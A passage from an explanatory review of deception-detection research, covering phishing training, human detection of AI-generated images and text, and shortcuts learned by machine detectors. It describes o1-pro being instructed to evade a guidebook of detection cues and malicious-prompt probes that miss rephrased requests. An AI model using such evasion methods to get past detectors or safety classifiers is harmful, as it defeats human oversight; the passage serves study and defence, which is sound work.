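The best remaining cues are mostly mismatches between the email and what the recipient knows about the workplace. General training can't cover these mismatches individually, because offices differ in details such as how they normally send documents. Outsiders also find them harder to avoid, though an attacker who has been reading a stolen mailbox would know the local habits. The requested action is the hardest of these cues to remove, because the attacker needs the recipient to take it.

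Francia and colleagues included no legitimate emails, so we don't know how often people would raise the same objections to a real colleague's email. Real colleagues do sometimes email a document when everyone else uses Teams. Participants who expected phishing may also have found reasons for suspicion that they wouldn't have looked for on a busy morning.

### Teaching a procedure in place of a list

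If the useful signs depend on the recipient's own situation, it may be better to teach people how to handle a request than what a bad email looks like. Researchers call one version of this mindfulness training, though it involves no meditation. *Mindfulness and Phishing Resistance* (Greene, 2021) describes it as following a process instead of a rule, in which people stop before responding, consider what the sender wants, and only then act. Robinson's *Reducing Employee Phishing Risk with Mindfulness Training* summarises the steps as stop, think and check, where checking usually means a phone call.

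*Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques* (Jensen, Dinger and colleagues, 2017) reports the main field test. The participants were 355 students, teaching staff and other employees at an American university that already gave them regular rule-based guidance. Some got more rule-based training and others got mindfulness training, either as plain text or as text with graphics. Ten days later, the researchers sent them simulated phishing emails, some generic and some customised.

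People with mindfulness training did better. Robinson reports that about 24% of people without new training fell for the phishing, compared with 11.8% after rule-based training and 7.5% after mindfulness training. The co-author Ryan Wright puts the advantage of mindfulness at 38% in Newman (2018), *How mindfulness can help prevent hacks, and four more cybersecurity tips*. That is a relative figure, and Robinson's rates give a similar 36%. In absolute terms, about 4 fewer people in every 100 fell for the phishing after mindfulness training than after rule-based training.

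The 4.3-point difference between those raw rates could be due to chance. Even if all 355 participants had been split evenly between the two kinds of training, with no control group, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +10. Jensen and colleagues also looked at participants' characteristics, which may have made their analysis more precise. The improvement appeared especially among people who were confident that they could detect phishing, who paid little attention to how they used email, or who saw little risk online.

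The comparison was also not quite even. Participants had already heard the rules many times, whereas the mindfulness training was new to them, and they may have paid more attention to it for that reason. An organisation that has only ever taught mindfulness might see the same boost from introducing a list of cues.

Wilder (2019), in *Assessing the Presence of Mindfulness within Cyber and Non-Cybersecurity groups*, found no significant correlation between people's scores on a standard mindfulness questionnaire and how easily they fell for phishing. This is consistent with the field test, because being generally attentive is different from having a routine for handling email. It does suggest that the routine is worth teaching, rather than mindfulness in general.

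### How long the advantage lasts

*Learning not to take the bait* (Nguyen, Jensen and Day, 2023) reports a longer experiment with 453 undergraduates, which compared rule-based training, mindfulness training and a control condition. The researchers tested how well the students could tell phishing from legitimate emails straight after training and again ten weeks later. They also sent simulated phishing emails to the students' own inboxes after one week and after eight.

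Students given mindfulness training did better than those given rule-based training, both at telling the two kinds of email apart and at resisting the simulated attacks. With about 150 students per condition, a simple comparison would have needed a difference of roughly 0.23 standard deviations to reach significance, so the advantage was probably not trivial. The students with mindfulness training were no more likely to miss legitimate emails, so the training seems to have improved discrimination and not just moved the cut-off.

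The experiment also varied "overlearning", continuing to practise a skill after mastering it. Students who overlearned fell for fewer simulated attacks but also became more cautious, which looks more like a shift in the cut-off. Overlearning helped about equally with both kinds of training, but it helped less than using mindfulness training instead of rule-based training.

The 2023 article presents the results as evidence that the benefits of mindfulness are stable. Nguyen's *Learning Not to Take the Bait*, the 2018 dissertation behind the article, reports that the ability to tell phishing from legitimate email decayed at a similar rate after both kinds of training. Both descriptions can be true, because mindfulness training can keep its lead while its effect fades. Suppose d′, which measures this ability, starts at 1.8 after mindfulness training and 1.5 after rule-based training, and both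 fall by 0.4 over ten weeks. Mindfulness training is still 0.3 ahead, but its users have lost just as much ability. People can stop following a procedure just as they can forget a list of rules, so both kinds of training need refreshers.

All of these results come from universities, mostly from students, who have less experience with invoices and payroll requests than the office staff attackers target. Matthew Jensen co-authored both main experiments, so a test by an independent team would be valuable.

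More importantly for transfer, neither experiment was designed to compare emails that had the usual red flags with emails that didn't. The customised emails in the 2017 test probably came closest to having none, but an email can mention the recipient's university and still have a suspicious address. The researchers also didn't adapt their emails to get past the rules taught to one group or the stop-and-check procedure taught to the mindfulness group.

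### Whether attackers can game a procedure

"Stop, think and check" combines two different defences. Stopping and thinking gives people time to notice something wrong with the email. Robinson largely attributes the benefit to people using cues they have already learned. If that is the only way the procedure works, it depends on cues as much as the list of red flags does, and thinking about an email with nothing visibly wrong won't reveal anything.

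Checking works differently because it brings in information from outside the email. Phoning a supplier about a new bank account can expose a fraud even if the email contains no mistakes, just as an investigator can test an alibi by calling a witness. But the experiments recorded whether people fell for the phishing, not whether they checked, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from checking, the stronger part of the procedure.

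An attacker can still interfere with a check. A phone number in the email may belong to the attacker, so the employee has to take the number from existing records. If the attacker has taken over a colleague's account, a reply goes to the attacker, so the employee has to use another channel. The question also has to be specific, because a supplier who confirms sending an invoice has not confirmed the account number on it.

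Asking a coworker is easier, and Newman reports Wright's finding that people take security questions to coworkers before going to the IT department. A coworker may have seen the same scam or be less rushed. But unless the coworker knows something about the request, they can only judge it from the same email.

Deciding which emails to check is another weak point. Confirming 100 emails a day at three minutes each would take an employee five hours, so people need a rule for choosing. An attacker can try to avoid triggering that rule. If the rule is to check anything that looks odd, people are relying on red flags again. A rule to check any request to pay into a new account is much harder to avoid, because the fraud depends on that request.

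Emails that lead to a fake login page need a different rule, since links are so common. The employee can ignore the link and open the real site from a bookmark, which takes a few seconds and doesn't require deciding whether the email is genuine. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching people to use known portals and contacts in this way. This doesn't help with a shared document that can be reached only through the link.

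### What checking costs

Whether a check is worth the trouble depends on how often it will uncover a fraud and how much the fraud would cost. If a check always works, it pays when

share of requests that are fraudulent × chance that an unchecked fraud succeeds × loss > cost of a check

Suppose a phone call to verify a request takes three minutes of an employee's time, worth $2, and an unchecked fraud succeeds one time in ten. If a successful fraud costs $20,000, the call is worth making as long as at least one request in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the loss is only $200, at least one request in ten would have to be fraudulent. An accounts department can therefore save money by verifying changes of bank details, even if verifying every shared document would waste time.

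Checking also makes false alarms less harmful. If an employee deletes a genuine invoice because it looks suspicious, a supplier goes unpaid. If the employee phones the supplier instead, the mistake takes a few minutes to clear up. An organisation can therefore have employees check emails that are much less suspicious than those it would have them delete. Checking still delays honest people, though, and employees will soon stop making confirmation calls to a manager who gets annoyed by them.

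Practice may help some organisations change this. Chen, Sacré and colleagues trained employees of a European university through group discussion and role-playing, in an experiment with 105 people. Both formats raised participants' confidence in dealing with phishing and encouraged them to seek support. People who have practised an awkward phone call may be more willing to make one, although confidence alone is a poor measure of protection.

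When someone reports a phishing email to the security team, one investigation can protect everyone who received the same message. At the company that Rozema and Davis studied, somebody reported the simulated email before anyone clicked on it in 36% to 55% of the combinations of lure and training group. A security team that acted at once could have removed those emails in time. Training did not significantly improve these figures. Also, when an attack is tailored to one person, there are no other recipients to warn. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, among people who would not open the link, the share who chose to report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more personal, while more chose to delete it.

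The hardest part may be keeping up the habit of verifying. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, an employee who checks every request will hear "yes, that was me" 999 times for every fraud, and skipping the next call will seem reasonable. For bank details, the organisation can avoid relying on the habit by having its payment system hold money for a new account until a second person has recorded the confirmation call.

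## Training people to recognise AI-generated images and text

Cues in AI-generated images and text can disappear even when nobody is trying to escape detection, because developers keep improving image generators and language models. We can call this drift, to distinguish it from deliberate removal by someone who, like the attackers and liars in the previous sections, has a reason to remove particular cues.

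The earlier rule about when adversaries benefit from removing a cue doesn't predict which cues will disappear as developers improve their image generators. Extra fingers annoy customers, so developers have a reason to fix them even if no training mentions them, and fraudsters get the improvement without any effort. Customers may like flawless skin or not notice it, so that cue could last until somebody removes it on purpose.

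The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates drift with four pictures that leading generators made from the same prompt between 2022 and 2025. The later pictures look much more realistic. *AIGI-26* (2026), a collection of images for testing detectors, likewise describes visible faults, or artefacts, as changing and becoming less conspicuous.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) found that people caught 52.6% of fake clips from seven recent video generators, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% for two other recent collections of fakes. Viewers wrongly flagged 24% of the real clips, so people who could not tell real from fake would have caught about 24% of the fakes. The 52.6% rate is therefore well above chance, although the paper calls it near chance. Viewers' d′, a measure of how well they distinguished real from fake, was about 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 for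 the other collections if false alarms were the same. Some of that difference may come from the kind of fake, because the other collections include swapped faces and the new one has entirely generated scenes.

### A half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested a 30-minute lesson on 32 analysts who worked for the US government. An expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and explained five kinds of artefact:

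- anatomical, such as malformed hands
- stylistic, such as waxy skin
- functional, such as objects that could not work or garbled lettering
- physical, such as shadows that don't match the light
- sociocultural, such as clothes that don't belong in the setting

The expert also warned against relying on any single cue and used the real images to show that ordinary photographs have faults too, such as compression marks.

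Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and another 40 after it. Half started with set A and finished with set B, and the others did the reverse. Results for the same images can therefore be compared before and after the lesson, although different people judged them each time.

Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4) from a baseline of 72% and cut false alarms by 14.2 points (0.7 to 27.7). But the accuracies implied by their statistical model show that the term behind these figures does not measure the lesson's effect.

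| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

Analysts who started with set B rose from 68% to 78% when they switched to set A after the lesson, while those who started with set A rose from 72% to 73% when they switched to set B. The reported 9 points are the difference between these two improvements. Because both groups took the lesson, its effect cancels out, leaving twice the difference in difficulty between the sets. Comparing scores on the same set before and after the lesson gives gains of 6 points for set A and 5 for set B. By the same method, the false-alarm rate fell by only about 3 points, from 36% to 33%, while the hit rate rose by about 8 points.

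The lesson still seems to have worked. In a separate analysis that avoids this problem by averaging the two groups, d′ rose by 0.36, an increase that chance would rarely produce. Analysts also became slightly more inclined to call images AI-generated, which is consistent with the recalculated figures but not with a large fall in false alarms. Nobody took both tests without the lesson, so practice may have contributed to the gain. Five images appeared in both the lesson and the test, but even perfect memory of them would account for less than 2 points.

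The test images and the lesson's examples both came from 2024 systems, including Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. The trial therefore shows that people could apply the lesson to new images from generators from the same year, which is the easiest of the four tests described at the start.

The analysts' comments give some reason to hope that the training might help on harder tests. The share of comments explaining why an image looked AI-generated that mentioned anatomy fell from 58% before the lesson to 44% afterwards, while mentions of style and of objects that could not work, such as a chair with a levitating seat, became more common. People who look for several kinds of fault lose less when developers fix one of them. But only 24 analysts left comments, and they left fewer than half as many after the lesson as before it.

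### How well people do without a lesson

Untrained viewers' accuracy varies so much between studies that training can seem either unnecessary or hopeless. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people were right 85.2% of the time when judging real portraits and portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 produced in July 2025. (By July 2026, the best AI models were more accurate than people in their twenties on portraits from these two generators, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).) In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people were right only 54% of the time when judging real photographs and portraits from Midjourney v7.

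The generators and the real photographs differed, and so did the way images were selected. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. A fraudster can do the same without knowing any list of cues. If only one image in ten has no visible fault, ten attempts give a 65% chance of getting at least one faultless image. Discarding the others is an easy way to remove red flags deliberately, so a lesson tested on typical output may do much worse against the images people choose to post.

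Kim and Kim also asked viewers which cues they had used. On phones, people who mentioned texture scored 4 points higher than similar people who did not. The difference was 2.4 points for a painting-like appearance and 1.9 points for intuition. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an overall impression can be useful even when someone cannot point to a specific mistake.

Online communities can pool what their members notice. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum where people post images and videos and others discuss whether they are real. For 285 posts whose submitters later revealed the answer, the community's overall judgement was right 72.3% of the time. It caught 80% of the AI-generated posts and wrongly flagged 33% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

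Over roughly a year, the odds that the community would wrongly flag a real post rose by about 16% a month. The community also seems to have caught more of the AI posts, but its overall accuracy did not change significantly. It looks as though members became more suspicious rather than more skilled. If the generators were improving at the same time, though, members may have had to learn something to keep their accuracy steady.

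Most explanations in the comments (70%) pointed to something visible or audible in the post, and only 4% involved tracing it to its source. But source evidence appeared in 21% of the forum bot's summaries of each discussion. Elmas interprets this as a sign that one person who finds the original can settle the matter for everyone. An image search that finds a photograph published in 2015 is good evidence, however realistic the latest generator is. But a new AI image may have no earlier source to find, so failing to find one proves little.

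### Shared intuitions about human writing

Text has no hands or shadows to inspect, so people rely on their ideas about how humans write. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, 2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether AI had written profiles of the kind found on dating, job and holiday-rental sites. In the three main experiments, people were right only 50% to 52% of the time, and neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped noticeably.

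Participants agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they were not guessing at random. They tended to think a profile was human if it used the first person or mentioned family, although neither feature was significantly more common in human profiles. They also took grammatical problems as a sign of AI, but these were more common in human writing.

The profiles did contain useful cues. AI profiles were more often repetitive or nonsensical, and a simple rule based on other readers' reports of these faults was right 58.8% of the time. People's mistaken ideas cancelled out what they gained from these cues. Drift also removes cues of this kind, since every user of a language model wants its output to make sense.

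Jakesch and colleagues then exploited the shared intuitions by training software to predict which profiles people would take for human and using it to select AI profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles humans had written. That gives a d′ of about −0.4, so readers would have done better by reversing their answers. This deliberate attack targeted people's beliefs about human writing rather than any real trace of AI.

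### Learning from feedback without any cues

Feedback can weaken such beliefs. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 Czech speakers on pairs of short passages that continued the same text, one by its human author and one by GPT-4o, and asked them to pick the human one. One group learned after each pair whether they were right, and the other got no results until the end. Neither group was given cues to look for.

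The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%. The feedback group improved during the session, so its accuracy by the end was higher than its average.

People in both groups usually found the AI passage easier to read, yet tended to assume that the more readable passage was human. Those who got feedback relied less on this assumption and on the idea that AI writing is formal and static. Without feedback, people who were completely confident did worse than chance, whereas the most confident people in the feedback group were usually right.

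Feedback may have worked here but not for Jakesch and colleagues because people saw two versions side by side, which makes differences in style easier to notice. The two studies also used different models and kinds of text. Every AI passage in this experiment came from GPT-4o, so it shows that people can learn to recognise one model's style, but it did not test how well they would recognise text from the next model.

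### Expert readers and an attack on their own list

The best evidence on what happens when generators change comes from people with no formal training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired five people who regularly used language models for writing or editing. These five judged five batches of 60 articles, with each batch half human-written and half AI-generated. Four other people, who rarely used language models or never used them for writing, judged only the first batch. The second group caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged 51.7% of the human ones, which is close to guessing.

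The batches became harder. The AI-generated articles came first from GPT-4o, then from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then from GPT-4o with paraphrasing, and then from o1-pro, a model released during the study. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to write down the cues they used and combined these into a guidebook. They gave the guidebook to o1-pro and told it to avoid those cues, so that a reader who followed the guidebook would not detect its articles. They call this "humanising" the text.

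The table gives each expert's hit rate, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
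| 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
| Majority vote | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The experts' majority vote was wrong about one article in 300, but individual experts were less reliable. Expert 2 depended heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, had never used Claude, and did much worse on Claude's articles. Expert 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, as Jakesch's participants had done with contractions, but o1-pro used plenty of both. The cue failed on both the ordinary o1-pro articles (drift) and the humanised ones (attack).

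Words and phrases were the most common cue, appearing in 53% of the experts' explanations. Sentence structure appeared in 36%, grammar in 25%, originality in 24% and the sound of quotations in 22%. The guidebook made words and phrases less useful as a cue. Among correct judgements of o1-pro's articles, the share that mentioned them fell from 57% to 42% after humanising.

Other cues survived because the model could avoid a word such as "crucial" when told to, but could not so easily write something original, such as interviewees who each spoke differently. Removing one cue sometimes created another. The humanised articles often replaced invented names with those of real people, but gave those people titles such as "Dr." far more often than journalists do.

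The experts also paid attention to different things. One focused on whether quotations sounded natural, another on how the article flowed. If the other experts' mistakes were unrelated, the panel would miss only about 3% of humanised articles, even with expert 3 missing all of them. An organisation that teaches everyone the same list of red flags may lose this protection.

Russell and colleagues also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and asked it to judge the articles, which shows what the list was worth without the people who wrote it. These are its hit rates:

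| GPT-4o as the reader | o1-pro | o1-pro humanised |
|---|---|---|
| Without the guidebook | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| With the guidebook | 80.0% | 3.3% |

This is close to the two-by-two design described earlier. The list improved detection by 23 points on ordinary articles but not at all on articles written to evade it. Each cell has only 30 AI articles, and a second model, o1, did worse with the list even on the ordinary ones. But the human panel that supplied the list caught every humanised article, so the experts evidently knew more than they had written down or could notice new oddities as they read.

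Using a language model every day doesn't necessarily turn people into experts. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they did. Russell and colleagues chose their experts partly by testing them. Only four of ten experienced candidates passed, and they joined the one strong performer from the original group. The later batches are a fair test of these five people but are weak evidence of what experience would do for anyone else. The newest model in the study dates from 2024, and a current one might follow the guidebook much better.

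### Lists, examples and feedback compared

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared several ways of training people to spot AI images in an analysis of 1,112 Americans. Some read a short list of the same five kinds of artefact that the analysts learned. Others got the list with a labelled example of each kind, and others judged ten images with feedback but no cues. The d′ values below come from the group averages.

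| Training | AI images flagged | Real images flagged | d′ | AI images flagged two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 63.5% |
| List | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 68.1% |
| List with examples | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 68.4% |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 | 63.6% |

A game and an explanation of how image generators work did not help significantly either. People who saw the examples caught many more AI images than people who saw the plain list, but they also flagged more real photographs, so their d′ was hardly higher. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the training did not make people more suspicious of real images, but their data can't rule out a 9-point fall in the examples group's accuracy on real images. The case for examples therefore depends partly on other evidence, including an earlier experiment cited by Kamali and colleagues in which a written checklist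 alone made no significant difference.

After two weeks, both lists had an advantage of 4 to 5 points over no training, but it was no longer statistically significant. About 30% of participants had dropped out by then, so the benefit may have shrunk without disappearing.

Ten rounds of feedback may have been too few. The AI images in those rounds also had obvious errors, because they were the same images used to illustrate the artefacts for the other groups. People may have learned to expect equally obvious errors in the test.

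DALL-E 3 made most of the lesson's examples, but the test images came from several sources, including Midjourney and DALL-E 3, so some of what people learned may have carried over to other generators of a similar age. Geissler, Kamali, Milička and their respective colleagues did not test whether the learning carried over to a later generation. Their experiments show that lists with examples can help with images, and feedback with text, while the generator stays roughly the same. They don't show which of the three methods would work best as generators change.

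A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could train people on images from an older generator, then have trained and untrained people judge images from both that generator and a newer one.

Until someone runs that test, trainers can at least keep their material current. A bank has to wait for new phishing attacks before it can teach from them, but anyone can make correctly labelled AI images with the latest generator in a few minutes. Feedback training is easier to update than a written list, because trainers can add new images without working out which cues have changed. To update a list, someone has to find the new artefacts and delete those that generators no longer produce, so that trainees don't take a normal hand as proof that a picture is real.

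## How machine detectors learn spurious features, and how to find them

People are usually taught which cues to look for, but a machine detector finds its own in examples that its developers have labelled deceptive or honest. Training adjusts the detector until it makes few mistakes on these examples. Any feature that predicts the label helps to reduce mistakes, whether or not it has anything to do with deception, and the examples don't show which features are relevant.

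### Two features and one attack

A phishing detector might be trained on equal numbers of phishing and honest emails, using two features. The first, a request to pay into a new account, is a real sign of fraud. It appears in 80% of the phishing emails and 20% of the honest ones, so it agrees with the label 80% of the time. The second, a missing company footer, agrees with the label 95% of the time, but only because the archive that supplied the phishing emails usually deletes footers.

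A naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest kinds, treats the features as separate pieces of evidence and adds them up. Each feature's weight depends on how often it agrees with the label:

payment request: ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39

missing footer: ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94

The detector scores each email by adding the weights of features that point to phishing and subtracting the weights of features that point to legitimate mail. It flags every email that scores above zero.

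| Payment request | Footer | Score | Flagged? | Phishing emails | Honest emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Missing | 4.3 | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| No | Missing | 1.6 | Yes | 19% | 4% |
| Yes | Present | −1.6 | No | 4% | 19% |
| No | Present | −4.3 | No | 1% | 76% |

The footer decides every case because its weight, 2.94, is larger than the payment request's, 1.39. On emails from the same sources, the detector is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for a rule that uses only the payment request, so training for accuracy favors the footer.

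Now attackers paste a footer into every phishing email. Such an email can score at most about −1.6, so the detector catches none of them, while still flagging 5% of honest mail. A detector that used only the payment request would have caught 80%. The original detector would fail in the same way without deliberate evasion if the phishing emails in deployment had kept their footers.

The detector's ranking of emails degrades less than its verdicts. AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.76, and lowering the cut-off to −2 would catch 80% of the phishing again, but it would also flag 24% of honest mail. A detector with more real signs would also hold up better. With three independent signs as good as the payment request, it would still flag the 51% of disguised emails that showed all three. But a majority vote of the three signs, ignoring the footer, would catch 90%.

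Researchers call a rule like "no footer means phishing" a shortcut, because it works on test items from the same source as the training items but fails elsewhere. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass and fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

### Image detectors that learned compression and size

Datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images usually pair photographs from the web with images straight from a generator. The photographs tend to be JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space, while the AI images tend to be PNG files, which keep all of it. All six datasets that Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) listed in *Fake or JPEG?* had this difference.

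They first compressed the AI images in one of the datasets, GenImage, and detectors began to classify those images as natural. This is weak evidence by itself, because compression may also erase traces that the generator left. So they took uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces, and compressed those. One detector had learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. It classified 80% of the photographs as natural before compression, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression.

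Detectors had also learned to use image size as a cue. One trained on large images from the generator Midjourney did worse on large photographs, and one trained on tiny images from BigGAN did worse on tiny photographs. When Grommelt and colleagues trained a standard detector on photographs and AI images with matching compression and size, its average accuracy across eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though matching left less than a quarter of the training images. Accuracy fell in a few cases. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 points on images from the generator Wukong, which are the same size, so size had probably inflated the earlier result.

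Developers have only partly fixed this since. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) treats compressing GenImage's AI images to match the photographs as established practice. But *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection in which all the real images share one set of compression settings and all the AI images share another, so a program could separate them using the file header alone. Ricker and colleagues tested six detectors published between 2023 and 2025 for sensitivity to compression, resizing, rotation and removal of colour, and found none completely free of bias. Two gave lower AI scores to more heavily compressed images, whether real or AI-generated, so anyone could lower a fake's score by saving it at lower quality.

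### Text detectors, line breaks and newer models

In text, the giveaway can be even more trivial. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, built a simple classifier from 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, that ignored which words a text contained. On three collections of scientific abstracts, its F1 score was between 0.95 and 0.997, while the best of three proper detectors reached 0.87. In one collection, labeling every text with a double space as human was 99% accurate. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks and spacing of their source files, while the language models had produced clean blocks of text.

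Shortcuts may also explain some past success at detecting human lies. Some datasets combined honest reviews from genuine sources with fake ones written by other people on request, so any difference between the two groups of writers also separates honest reviews from fake ones. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) instead had people argue for a statement and recorded whether they believed it. Classifiers that did well on some established datasets did little better than chance on these arguments, and the words that predicted deception differed from one dataset to the next. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that the earlier success came largely from how the data were collected. That is plausible, but arguing for something one doesn't believe may also leave fewer traces than inventing an experience.

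Asking a general-purpose language model who wrote a text requires no training collection, so it avoids the quirks of one. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* with 15 models from three generations. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, then judged all 15,000 AI texts and 1,000 human texts. The table gives the share of AI texts that each generation missed and its false-alarm rate.

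| Detectors | Missed, texts by 2023–24 models | Missed, texts by 2024–25 models | Missed, texts by 2026 models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 models | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 models | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 models | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The newest detectors missed about twice as many texts from the newest models as from older ones. This is drift, since nobody had told the models to evade detection. But the choice of detector mattered much more than the age of the text, so an organisation can more than make up for the drift by replacing its detector.

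The newest detectors' results may somewhat overstate how well they work. They may have been trained on the public collection that the human texts came from. The AI texts were also all plain, continuous prose, as Yuan and colleagues had requested, so any leftover formatting in a human text would have marked it as human.

The models also generated explanations for their verdicts, and the same feature could lead to opposite conclusions. For one text about medical malpractice, DeepSeek-V3 cited its detail and coherence as evidence of a human author, while the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited its predictable transitions and even tone as evidence of a machine. These explanations may be rationalisations, so they are weak evidence of which features the models used.

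### Prompt classifiers that learned wording

Companies that run language models want to catch malicious prompts, such as requests for help with a crime. One method that takes little compute is a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations the language model produces as it processes prompts. The companies hope these activations capture a request's meaning as well as its wording.

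Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts from two other collections, depending on the model and the training data. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections, mostly scoring above 95%.

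Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless without changing their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 79% of the harmless versions from one collection, but only 4% after GPT-4o had rephrased them. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing them, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

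The training data seems at least as much at fault as the probing method, which Wang and colleagues blame. The data contained no harmless requests phrased like the malicious ones, and a probe that separated the two kinds by phrasing made almost no mistakes. When asked directly whether prompts were malicious, three of the language models classified at least 96.5% correctly in every collection tested. So the models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had not learned to use that ability.

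### How to look for shortcuts

Before anyone trains a detector, auditors can list everything besides deception that differs between the two classes, such as who collected the items and when, which program saved the files, and the items' length, topic and language. They can also train a classifier to guess which source each item came from. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, and the classifier identified the right collection 96.6% of the time. Many of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source.

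Next, the auditor builds test sets in which each suspicious feature points to the wrong label. For the phishing detector, these would contain phishing emails with footers and honest emails without them. The detector would get every one of these wrong, while one that used only the payment request would still be right 80% of the time. Real collections may contain too few such examples, but an auditor can create them by editing, provided the edit changes nothing else.

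Editing also needs a control, because some detectors react to any change. Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped the lines of AI-written abstracts to match the human ones, without changing a word. As a control, they re-wrapped the same abstracts in the usual AI format. On the three collections of abstracts, the human format reversed between 42% and 58% of one public detector's correct verdicts, over and above the control. In a different collection, where the AI texts had line breaks and the human ones didn't, the effect went the other way, which is strong evidence that the detector was using the line breaks.

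The direction of the change matters as well. To show this, Ricker and colleagues trained three small image detectors and measured how much compression changed the detectors' scores, which run from 0 (real) to 1 (AI).

| Training images | Average change for real images | Average change for AI images |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds randomly compressed | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
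| Only AI images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

If compression only destroyed useful evidence, the scores for real and AI images would both move towards the middle of the scale, as they do slightly in the first row. If the detector relies on a shortcut, both move in the same direction. This shift may not show up in accuracy. One of the six published detectors became slightly more accurate under compression on one set of images, even though its scores shifted towards "real" for every kind of image.

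A trivial baseline takes an afternoon and often reveals a spurious feature before other methods do. If file size, text length or a count of double spaces separates the classes almost perfectly, a more sophisticated detector's high score on that collection is little evidence that it has learned anything more. The baseline's success doesn't prove that the detector uses the same shortcut, though. Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out that some language models discard extra spaces before processing a text, so those models can't use double spaces.

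The last step is to hold out whole sources instead of random items. Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on random held-out prompts. When he held out each collection in turn and trained on the rest, the average AUROC was 0.912. The same probe caught 99% of the malicious prompts in one unseen collection but 43% in another. Even so, it did far better than Wang and colleagues' probes, which were trained on a single malicious collection.

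Testing a detector on a held-out source can't reveal a shortcut that all the sources share. A detector trained on five of the six image collections that Grommelt and colleagues listed could do well on the sixth by checking for compression. This is why the list of differences has to come before the held-out test.

### Remedies and what they miss

The most direct remedy is to break the link between the spurious feature and the label. If the developers restore the footers, a missing footer agrees with the label only half of the time, so its weight becomes ln 1 = 0 and the detector relies only on the payment request. But accuracy on the old test emails falls from 95% to 80%, so the better detector looks worse until it is tested on disguised phishing.

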